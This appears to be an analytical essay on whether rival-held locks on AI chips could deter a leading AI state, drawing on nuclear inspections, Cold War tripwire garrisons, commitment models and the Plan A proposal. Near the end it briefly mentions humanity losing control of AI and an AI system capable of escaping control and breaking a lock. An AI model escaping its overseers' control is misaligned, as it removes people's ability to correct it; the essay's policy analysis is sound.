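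An alarm of this kind is also likely to work only once. North Korea expelled the inspectors ten days after cutting the first seals, and in Iran the military response drove them out. In both cases, governments knew most at the time of the breach or attack and less each month afterward. Rivals of a leading AI state should expect the same if it disables their cameras, and they might have to choose a response before learning how many chips it had unlocked.

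Neither seals nor limits could make other states willing to act. Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with, and Israel, which considered Iran's programme a threat to its existence, acted without waiting for the Security Council. North Korea may already have had warheads, could devastate Seoul, and broke its seals while the United States was occupied with Iraq. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but none had much to do with how well the seals worked. Iran's breaches had also been public for six years before anyone used force, and for about half that time American officials had been describing its breakout time in days or weeks.

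Like Ukraine, North Korea and Iran were far weaker than the states that opposed them, which makes North Korea's success more troubling for the tripwire argument. The closest either case comes to a breach by the stronger side is the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018. The United States withdrew publicly, so there was no doubt about who was responsible, but the other parties had no effective way to punish it. The procedure for restoring UN sanctions applied only to sanctions on Iran. If the dispute process failed to resolve an Iranian complaint, Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, which it began to do a year after the withdrawal.

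## Small garrisons as tripwires

Governments that watched North Korea and Iran break their limits remained free to do nothing. During the Cold War, American strategists wanted to take that freedom away from their own government by stationing soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them, on the theory that no president could then stay out of the war. The idea of a tripwire comes from these garrisons, and political scientists have since tested it against archives and opinion surveys.

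### Schelling and the troops in Berlin

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observes that nobody doubted the United States would defend California, while some in France doubted that it would defend France. A government that wants others to believe it will fight for an ally has to leave itself almost no alternative. Schelling compares this to an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy can no longer hope that the army will retreat, and has to decide whether to advance against soldiers who can only fight. The enemy then has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a clash.

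West Berlin, a Western enclave inside communist East Germany, was Schelling's best-known example. The Western powers kept up to 12,000 troops there, far too few to stop the Soviet army. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) quotes Schelling's answer to what such a force could do: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would put the pride, honour and reputation of the United States at stake, so it would have to keep fighting. Schelling added that West Berlin was too small for anyone to overlook a minor encroachment.

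In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling criticises the habit of treating a tripwire as something that either works or doesn't, when the attacker faces a range of probabilities. Suppose that seizing a city is worth 10 to an attacker if nobody responds, and that a response would leave it 1,000 worse off than before. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of a response is above about 1 per cent. If a response would leave it only 20 worse off, the chance has to be above about 33 per cent. A doubtful tripwire may therefore be good enough if it could trigger nuclear war, but much less so if the likely response is sanctions.

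If the troops served only as a tripwire, a smaller force would work just as well. Britain used similar reasoning in a 1957 defence review about its army in West Germany, which shrank from 77,000 to 64,000 troops over the following year.

### Attackers who expected to finish first

Reiter and Poast think small garrisons deter much less than Schelling supposed. Their first reason is that dead soldiers do not always lead to war. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941 and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew from both. The second reason is that an attacker may expect a response but still attempt what strategists call a fait accompli, hoping to take the territory before the response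 arrives. Driving it out may then not seem worth a war.

Reiter and Poast test the argument on three cases, chosen because the size of the garrison varied, good documents survive and the stakes were high. In one, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans thought that between 500 and 2,400 Americans were left, a force that American officials privately called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had promised that it would be over within days. He told Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

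The United States did go to war and prevented the North from conquering the South, but the prospect of that response had not deterred the attack. In the warning sum, Kim expected T to be days and R, the time American reinforcements would need, to be months.

But other things had also changed between 1949 and 1950. Stalin had come to see political advantages in a Korean war, including a way to stop China from becoming a rival leader of the communist world. Some historians also think he was encouraged by a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast respond by citing documents in which Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, but they don't claim that the troop withdrawal was enough to cause the war. A few hundred advisers are also a weak tripwire,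 and the case doesn't show what 5,000 combat troops would have done.

In the third case, Belgium in 1914, there was no garrison. German generals planned to cross Belgium and defeat France before Russia was ready. They assumed that Britain would join the war, but this did not trouble them much because they expected its army to arrive too late. Reiter and Poast infer that the generals would have learned nothing new from a token British force in Belgium, whereas a force large enough to slow them down might have kept the peace. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, estimated that attacking France directly would have set Germany back three months. The evidence about what the generals thought is good, but the conclusion that Germany would have held back is still a guess. It also depends on Reiter and Poast's view that the generals' opinions mattered more than those of German civilians.

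In both cases, the attacker's worry was delay, which a chip lock can also cause. Locks that a leading state could break in two days would be about as useful as the advisers in South Korea, while locks that took a year to break would be more like the 20,000 troops, although those troops could also have fought back.

### Do deaths make the public want war?

In Schelling's account, much of the pressure comes from the American public. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward have tested this with surveys. They describe the first in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 features of the scenarios at random to estimate how much each feature changed support for American intervention.

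| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points, approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | No approval | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
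| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The first two rows are partial evidence for Schelling's view, since a small force raised support as much as a large one. But both effects were small, and a poor chance of success lowered support by about five times as much. An attacker that quickly makes its position look unassailable could therefore lower support by several times as much as the garrison raises it.

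Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the survey tested the effect of their presence, not of their deaths. Musgrave and Ward tested the effect of attacks in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Hypothetical attacks on American troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a wish for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave called the effect "surprisingly modest" in *Broken Escalator?*, a talk on the same experiments. A later version of the paper appeared in *Foreign Policy Analysis* in October 2023.

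Other studies have mixed findings. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which a president threatened an invader and then backed down. People disapproved more if the invader had killed 20 Americans, which suggests that deaths make it politically harder for a leader to back down after making a threat. But *Losing on the Home Front* finds that casualties among the international force in Afghanistan increased public demand for withdrawal. Those casualties came during a long war that the public could want to leave, whereas a garrison's deaths would come on the first day of a new one.

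These surveys are limited because a president decides whether to fight, and people answering questions about an imaginary country may react differently to real deaths. They also don't measure what an attacker believes, and a garrison could deter an attacker who overestimated American anger.

Garrisons are also meant to reassure allies. *Trivial Tripwires?* (Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, 2023) examines the role of military capabilities in that reassurance. A chip lock has to reassure the rival instead. *How did the U.S. reassure the public during the Russo-Ukrainian war?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries by Lauren Sukin and colleagues. Encouragingly, they argue that American restraint may build more confidence than displays of resolve. But the survey was observational, and its respondents lived in countries with American alliances and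 partnerships. A government that fears American power would probably be harder to reassure.

### The case for tripwires

Defenders of tripwires can reply that their critics count failures because successes leave little trace. A government that decides against an attack seldom says so, and may never have drawn up a plan. States also tend to put garrisons where they expect trouble, so the garrisons may have prevented some attacks even if the countries with them are attacked as often as those without. *Being There*, a 2017 paper on where states station their forces, says it is "simply not clear what deployments accomplish".

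Berlin shows how hard this is to settle. Reiter and Poast report that archives opened since the Cold War contain no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, and conclude that the garrison had nothing to deter. A defender of tripwires could answer that nobody planned an invasion because the garrison made it unthinkable. The documents offer some evidence against this, since Soviet and East German leaders spent their time on East Germany's economy, the flight of its people and Western recognition of the state. But the same documents show that these leaders worried about how the West would react to closing the border.

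Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, defends tripwires more precisely, arguing that a small force deters open war if its soldiers' deaths would arouse nationalism at home and if the defender can send enough troops afterwards to deny the attacker its gains. Slack studies French forces in Chad, the British in Cyprus and the Americans around Taiwan. In Chad, the French came and went between 1978 and 1987, and Libya won its victory while they were away. (An attacker may also take a withdrawal as a sign that the defender has lost interest, so the missing tripwire may not be the whole explanation.) In Cyprus, the tripwire failed because the British lacked the capacity to escalate. Slack also objects that statistical studies finding little benefit from troops abroad lump together forces of different kinds and purposes.

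Slack and his opponents are closer than they first appear. Slack argues that a tripwire needs reinforcements that can still change the outcome, and Reiter and Poast mainly object that reinforcements arrive too late. They disagree mostly about whether an attacker can be sure of finishing before reinforcements arrive.

Slack concedes that a determined attacker will look for ways to advance without triggering the tripwire. The Soviet Union did this in Berlin by repeatedly harassing Western access to the city, as George and Smoke (1974) describe in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*. Argentina tried something similar in the Falkland Islands in 1982. Its troops had orders to avoid killing members of the small British garrison, and they captured or bypassed all of them without killing any. Britain still sent a fleet and retook the islands.

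### Two conditions for a chip lock

*Credible Commitments*, lecture notes on deterrence, describes a hypothetical in which East Germany closes the road to West Berlin as an exercise of its sovereignty, then offers to supply the city in place of the West. No single step is clearly an invasion, but the Soviet side ends up with the city. The first condition for any tripwire is therefore that crossing it must be unmistakable. A chip lock meets this condition poorly if the leader moves in small steps, as Iran did. The leader might extend an emergency exemption from a day to a week, then from a few hundred chips to a few thousand. West Berlin was too small for anyone to ignore an encroachment, but small violations are easier to ignore in a fleet of 100,000 chips. An agreement would have to specify in advance which of these steps counts as a breach.

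The second condition is that crossing the tripwire must make a response more likely than it would be without the tripwire. Glenn Snyder, another Cold War strategist, noted in 1961 that nobody needs a garrison to learn of an invasion, because an army crossing a border is obvious. The garrison was there to commit the nuclear powers more strongly than a treaty would. By contrast, a chip lock can reveal a breach that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it does little to make anyone act.

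One reason is that breaking a chip's lock would leave nobody dead or captured, and many people would struggle to understand what had happened. If even attacks on soldiers raise support for escalation only modestly, and mainly through a wish for revenge, a technical breach in a foreign data centre is unlikely to cause much public outrage. The Falklands War shows that a country may fight without a massacre to avenge, but Britain had lost territory and its people were living under occupation. A rival would have lost a safeguard against future harm. That loss is more abstract, though the rival's government might find it at least as frightening.

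The lock could still help by giving the rival a clear occasion to act. Without it, the rival sees the leader's advantage grow a little each month, and no month is obviously the one in which to act. A breach gives the rival's government a specific date and a broken promise to cite when persuading hesitant ministers and allies. This benefit is real but probably modest, since North Korea's cutting of seals also provided a date and a broken promise but achieved little, and a rival of a leading AI state may have other reasons not to retaliate.

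A garrison and a chip lock also bind different parties. The United States put its own soldiers in Berlin, which committed it to respond to an attack, and the Soviet Union could not remove them without a fight. A chip lock restrains the leading state, but the deterrent is its rival's response. The rival has not committed itself and can still decide not to act if the lock is broken. The leader also has the harder thing to prove, because the lock is an assurance, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so.

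A rival could commit itself more firmly by keeping its own inspectors at the data centres year-round. Expelling them would be unmistakable, and harming them would cause an outcry in the rival's country that a disabled chip would not. But the leader would not need to harm them, because it could send them all home before tampering with any locks.

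## A leader strong enough to break the lock openly

A leader that no longer minded being caught would have reason to send the inspectors home. The last premise of the tripwire argument then fails, because the leader expects to gain more from the unlocked chips than its rivals could make it lose. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that once a country has a decisive strategic advantage, other countries by definition cannot hold it to its earlier treaties. Patell and Guest are nearly as pessimistic about this extreme case, but they also look for ways around it.

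### A penalty as large as the prize

Patell and Guest model two states, A and B. A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and B can still prevent this by going to war. Suppose, with invented figures, that each would lose 10 in a war. If B does not go to war, A may later use its advantage to crush B, and B would lose 50. An aggressive government in A would gain 30 from crushing B, while a restrained one would gain nothing. B does not know which kind of government A has.

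A might try to prove its restraint by publicly spending a large sum. A restrained government would spend up to 10, since that is what a war would cost it. But an aggressive government would spend up to 40, because the spending would avoid a war and also give it the chance to gain 30. It would match any sum a restrained government would spend, so B learns nothing from the spending.

A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its promise can do better. If the penalty is at least 30, even an aggressive government does best to leave B alone, though the penalty doesn't reveal A's intentions either. The penalty therefore has to be at least as large as the prize, which may be enormous if the prize is lasting dominance over every rival.

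The penalty also has to stay that large. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A promise made today has to hold in a future where the leader is much stronger and the old penalties hurt it less. A $600 billion penalty, for example, would be 2 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.2 per cent if AI made that economy ten times larger.

Their type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change. A new president may want things the last one did not, and the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the model, B holds back only if the chance of such a change is below the loss from war divided by the loss from being crushed, here 10/50, or 20 per cent. If a restrained government had a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass 20 per cent in the fifth year, soon after the end of one American presidential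 term.

Patell and Guest present this as a danger even to promises backed by penalties. However, in their model, a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government would work no matter when the government became aggressive. The shift to aggression matters if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders value dominance more than the negotiators allowed for.

### Reputation and the ABM Treaty

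A damaged reputation is the most familiar penalty, but it may be among the first to stop deterring a leader. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to trade or cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest think this is probably not enough to restrain it.

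The United States has openly abandoned a restraint on its own power before. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range missiles. This left each country exposed to the other's retaliation, which gave both a reason not to attack first. In December 2001, when the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was much weaker, the United States gave the required six months' notice, and its withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

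The withdrawal did little immediate harm, though opponents had warned of a new arms race. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never come into force. But the month before, it had signed another treaty with the United States that limited deployed warheads.

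A more serious response came later. Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), writes that the withdrawal and Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that those defences cannot stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself and which Russia might hide on the seabed. Putin unveiled it in March 2018, nearly 16 years after the treaty ended.

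The case gives the counterargument important support, because a dominant state left a restraint openly and the most damaging response came long after the president who made the decision had left office. But the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage. Russia could still destroy it, and American missile defences remained too small to change that, so Putin could stay calm. A rival would have more reason for alarm if it thought the unlocked chips could end its independence. The treaty also contained an exit clause, which spared the United States the charge of breaking its word, and a leader negotiating over chip locks would probably want one too.

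### Chips held abroad

Because damage to its reputation is such a weak penalty, Patell and Guest consider having the leader place something valuable in escrow, which it would lose by breaking its promise. If the leader got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Chips housed abroad avoid this problem because the leader can use them remotely and never needs them back. Alternatively, the leader could recover its deposit some years after reaching a certain level of AI, which would give its rivals those years to negotiate a settlement or catch up.

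Suppose a leader has a million chips and loses the 400,000 it keeps abroad. If its total had been doubling every ten months, and its factories kept delivering at that pace, it would replace them in roughly five months. A leader more than a year ahead might accept that setback, particularly if the remaining 600,000 chips were enough for its purposes.

Patell and Guest suggest keeping the deposit effective by increasing it as the economy grows, or by depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A government willing to crush its rivals seems unlikely to hold back to save artefacts, but the suggestion shows how hard it is to find a penalty that keeps its value.

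An aggressive leader might also take its chips back by force. The host can partly guard against this by destroying the chips as soon as it sees an attack on anyone, so that the leader has to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

This remedy would be hard to arrange. The host would need people on site who could wreck the chips within minutes and were allowed to do so without consulting anyone. But a false alarm would destroy hundreds of thousands of chips, so the leader would insist on checks, and each check would give it more time to intervene. The host would also have to be friendly enough for the leader to trust it with the chips, but independent enough to destroy them.

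### Where a foreign-held key fits

A foreign-held key most resembles what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, in which a mechanism locks or ruins some of a state's valuable assets if the state attacks first. This comparison is an inference, since they do not apply the idea to such a key. Their example is a switch that would cut the power to the leader's military data centres. The switch would need reliable evidence of an attack, and a rival might fake that evidence to trigger it. With a foreign-held key, the rival's government decides whether to keep signing licences, so no sensor has to recognise an attack. This makes the key harder to trigger with faked evidence, but the rival may hesitate to stop signing, or may stop out of spite.

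The penalty falls to zero as the leader unlocks its chips. To recover chips from a foreign host, the leader would have to defeat the host, which might be harder than defeating the locks. An agreement could use both safeguards by putting locked chips abroad and giving the rival the key. The leader would then still have to unlock any chips it seized before the host destroyed them.

Patell and Guest cite the permissive action links on nuclear weapons as evidence that some weapons can be credibly locked. But they note that these locks restrain individual officers rather than the military as a whole, and so don't restrain the state that owns the weapons. The Soviet locks in Ukraine did restrain a state, although it was much weaker than the state that held the codes.

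Even a penalty that works can lose its value if the leader builds new AI systems or chips outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest suggest that an attempt to do so could trigger the penalty, but someone would have to detect the attempt.

### Could AI make a state dominant?

All of this assumes that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who think it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Delaney puts the chance that such a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50 per cent. A reader who had studied the same question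 replied that it was below 10 per cent. Both estimates are personal judgements, and they mainly show how much informed people disagree.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear-armed states have been safe from a disarming attack largely because such an attack is too expensive to prepare. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a rival can add missiles for a tenth of what it costs to stop them. If AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the cost advantage instead. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, along with satellites and underwater drones to find its rival's submarines.

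The tenfold figure looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating both would still leave between a third and a half of the costs. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that much of this cost is intellectual work too. For instance, an instrument a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

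Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, doubts that any of this would end nuclear deterrence. The leader would have to destroy all its rival's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. The rival has many ways to respond, including decoys, hidden weapons, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the leader's cities in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A leader that became enormously rich through AI might find a nuclear-armed rival just as hard to conquer.

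Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make a related argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose many of its cities. The attacker also could not test the attack beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But both concede that very rapid progress could leave a state vulnerable until it adapted.

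The sceptics argue persuasively that a disarming attack would be difficult, but they assume that rivals would respond in time. The leader Pimpale describes wins by building faster and more cheaply than its rival can respond. Some of the researchers surveyed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) maintain that espionage could shorten the leader's advantage.

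If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival could always hurt the leader, so the leader would never be entirely free to ignore it. But the rival would also need a chip lock less, because its own weapons would already protect its survival. The lock would matter more against lesser forms of coercion, but a threat of nuclear war over those would be hard to believe. Countries without nuclear weapons would need the lock most, but they would also be least able to punish the leader for breaking it.

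### How much uncertainty helps

Doubt about decisive strategic advantage makes the leader's promise easier to believe. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to crush the rival. In the earlier example, the rival goes to war if it thinks the danger is above 20 per cent. Suppose it puts these three chances at 50, 60 and 70 per cent. Multiplied together, they make the danger 21 per cent, so war is slightly better than waiting. If a breakable lock only reduces the chance that the United States would use its advantage from 70 to 50 per cent, the danger falls to 15 per cent and the rival waits.

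The rival may also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. A breakable lock can do this much more easily than it can restrain a state whose dominance is certain and permanent.

The leader's own uncertainty matters too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. With slightly different letters, the prize has to be worth more than

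(k + (1 − π)H)/π

where k is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance that it succeeds, and H is the harm from retaliation if it fails. The paper uses the formula to contrast nuclear war with the AI race, in which it assumes that the winner dominates completely and nobody can retaliate. But the formula can also describe a leader that is thinking of breaking its locks and does not yet know whether it will become dominant. (This use of it is an inference.)

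Let k be 1 and H be 100. If the leader has a 50 per cent chance of becoming dominant before its rivals can hurt it, it would break the locks only if it valued dominance at more than 102. At 90 per cent the threshold is about 12, and at 99 per cent it is about 2. A leader that values dominance at 30 would break the locks once its chance of success passed about 78 per cent. To deter this leader, rivals need only keep the chance of failure above about 22 per cent.

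### Breaking the lock before dominance or after

The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the leader breaks its locks before or after it becomes dominant. A leader that has to break them to become dominant will be exposed for a while to whatever its rivals can do, while one that is already dominant can take its time. This application to chip locks is an inference, although Pimpale says similarly that a rival's attempts to sabotage the leader's AI work only if they come before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems.

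Whether the leader can become dominant before breaking the lock depends largely on what the lock limits. Suppose the leader promises only not to use AI against its rival. Its chips can then run at full capacity with licences the rival signs. The leader can use them to train better systems and design better weapons, and it might become dominant without breaking any locks. The rival could stop signing if it saw this coming, but it would have to recognise the danger in work that the agreement allowed.

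If the lock also limits how much computing the leader can use to train AI, the leader may have to break it before becoming dominant. Patell and Guest mostly leave such limits aside because they are asking how a state that already has a decisive strategic advantage could be trusted not to use it, though they acknowledge that the distinction is partly one of definition. Their pessimism about that case does not fully apply to a lock that keeps the leader from getting so far ahead. But Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer promises that let them keep their lead, so the leader would be less willing to accept such a lock.

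In practice the leader would become less vulnerable gradually, with no clear line between before and after. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that no discrete threshold separates superintelligence from what comes before it, and that what matters is the gap between the two countries. If a rival waited for proof of dominance, it would be too late to act, but acting at the first sign of a lead might start a needless war.

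Some routes to dominance would give more warning than others. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would take time to build, and other states could see them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an AI system better at analysing the intelligence the United States already collected could be almost invisible to American adversaries. If such a system could locate a rival's missiles, the rival might not know it had become vulnerable.

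A rival that recognised the danger would still have to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from doing something apparently harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might do so again if the other side's AI were plainly improving itself very rapidly. An openly broken lock might make the activity look less harmless, but war would be just as dangerous, so rivals would need responses short of war that still hurt the leading state.

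### Help at home and from allies

A government that broke the locks openly would also need its own people to go along with it. Companies would have to run the unlocked chips, officials would have to carry out the orders, and allies would have to keep supplying equipment. If enough of them refused, the breach would slow down or stop. (The argument about chip locks is an inference, but the sources support parts of it.)

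The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but never used them to disarm it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to be seen as the aggressor. He expects political and institutional limits of this kind to last longer than technical ones. Fearon similarly argues in the Perry World House volume that even if an AI system produces a brilliant idea for a weapon, people still have to build factories and make thousands of small decisions before an army can use it.

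AI might weaken these limits by replacing the employees who might object. Fearon cites a warning from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to one leader. Such a workforce could unlock chips and run data centres. Some of the firms would also gain from unrestricted chips.

Legal checks would help only if they covered what AI can do. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, which would make it harder for a president acting alone to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. But they also show how a badly worded law could fail to cover an AI attack. A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no service members and end sooner.

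Allies may have more leverage than domestic critics, at least at first. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage notes that American chip companies work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands to produce most of the world's advanced AI computing power. If those suppliers stopped cooperating, the leader would struggle to replace chips it had ruined while unlocking them or lost abroad. But the allies rely on the United States for their security and might well side with it. Their leverage would also shrink as the leader learned to make everything at home.

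### Why a leader would accept the lock

A leader would accept a lock mainly to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. Patell and Guest argue that a war with a near-equal rival would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it expected to win. They point out that the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war. Even so, they think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to anything as drastic as escrow or automatic degradation.

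How much a leader should give up depends on how likely an attack is. If a lock reduced the chance of war from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, it would be worth accepting only if it harmed the leader less than 3 per cent as much as the war would. A leader that feels safer will therefore give up less for reassurance. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think the risk is low, at least for now. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be very dangerous.

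Pimpale thinks a leader has no incentive to join a treaty that would benefit only the laggard, and observes that arms control has worked only where both sides bore similar burdens. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the leader could instead make its AI industry more resilient to attack. That would also make an attack less tempting, and the leader would not have to give anyone a key.

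American AI companies are not asking for such locks either. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls on the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and argues that talks on AI safety will go best while the lead is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. But the paper also denies that there is a point at which one side conclusively wins the competition. A government that accepted this would have more reason to bargain over limits, since it would still have to live with its rivals.

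Timing makes this harder, because the leader has most reason to accept a lock while its rivals can still hurt it, and less as it nears dominance. Its rivals would learn as little about its intentions from its consent as from its spending, so they should care more about what the lock prevents it from doing in the years before it is dominant. The leader has reason to be wary too. Patell and Guest warn that once it can make believable commitments, its adversaries may try to force it to make more, including some that go well beyond a promise to leave them alone.

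A leader might also keep the lock because it feared its own AI systems. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI, which would be a disaster for the leader too. A limit on how fast it could train new systems would then protect the leader, giving it a reason to keep the lock even if its rivals could not punish it. But that reason would last only as long as the leader believed in the danger, and an AI system capable of escaping its control might also be capable of breaking the lock.

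## Plan A's rival-held chip keys and the time they would buy

A lock does most to restrain a leading state before that state becomes dominant, so the lock's value depends on how quickly a breach could lead to dominance. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives enough figures for a rough estimate. It describes how the United States and China could slow AI development together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the proposal Plan A because they recommend it, but they put the chance of this plan or something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

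Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year (*First look*, 2026).

### Keys, Mongolia and a reserve

Under Plan A, the two countries would hold back the most dangerous research but keep building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, they could race with far more computing power than before. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres, and calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

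Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explains two ways of doing this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the first, each country would hold the key to the other's chips. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops into the other's data centres, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived. Kokotajlo hopes this would be nearly bloodless, whereas Chinese missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia could start a world war.

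Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because somebody might hack the chips, while a data centre in Mongolia is harder to fake. Politics is another reason, since some people told the authors that Americans would never build in Mongolia, and others said that politicians would never trust a technical switch. Plan A treats the chip lock as breakable and backs it with a form of the escrow that Patell and Guest describe, except that the rival can enforce it directly.

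Each country also keeps a reserve of chips in "cold storage", which the other cannot destroy. The reserves match what each had before the deal, which is meant to return both to roughly where they started if the deal collapses.

To catch cheating, the two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he and his co-authors estimate this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. He expects the monitoring equipment to take a year or two to develop.

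### How fast a race could go

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, calls the new chips "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to the end of 2033, and then by between 1.3 and 2 times a year until 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, then with C times as much computing power it takes

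T ≈ 365 / C^0.7 days

The exponent is 0.7 because 10^0.7 is about 5. At the start of 2033, C is about 100, so the explosion is 25 times faster and takes about 15 days. By 2040, C is about 10,000, so the explosion is roughly 600 times faster and takes 14 or 15 hours.

The 2040 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, even if the rule is right. Davidson assumes growth in the middle of the range after 2033. The explosion would take about 37 hours in 2040 at the lower end of that range and about five hours at the upper end. The calculation also uses the whole world's computing power, but a defector would have only its own. The United States held 80 per cent of the total before the deal and would hold 35 per cent in 2040. If the one-year estimate refers to the United States racing alone with its 80 per cent, the explosion would take it about 25 hours in 2040.

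In Kokotajlo's less dramatic example, a country that is a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. That is still too fast for most treaties. A defector might also start further ahead, because companies would have to publish new AI techniques even when governments had banned their use, and the defector could adopt them all at once.

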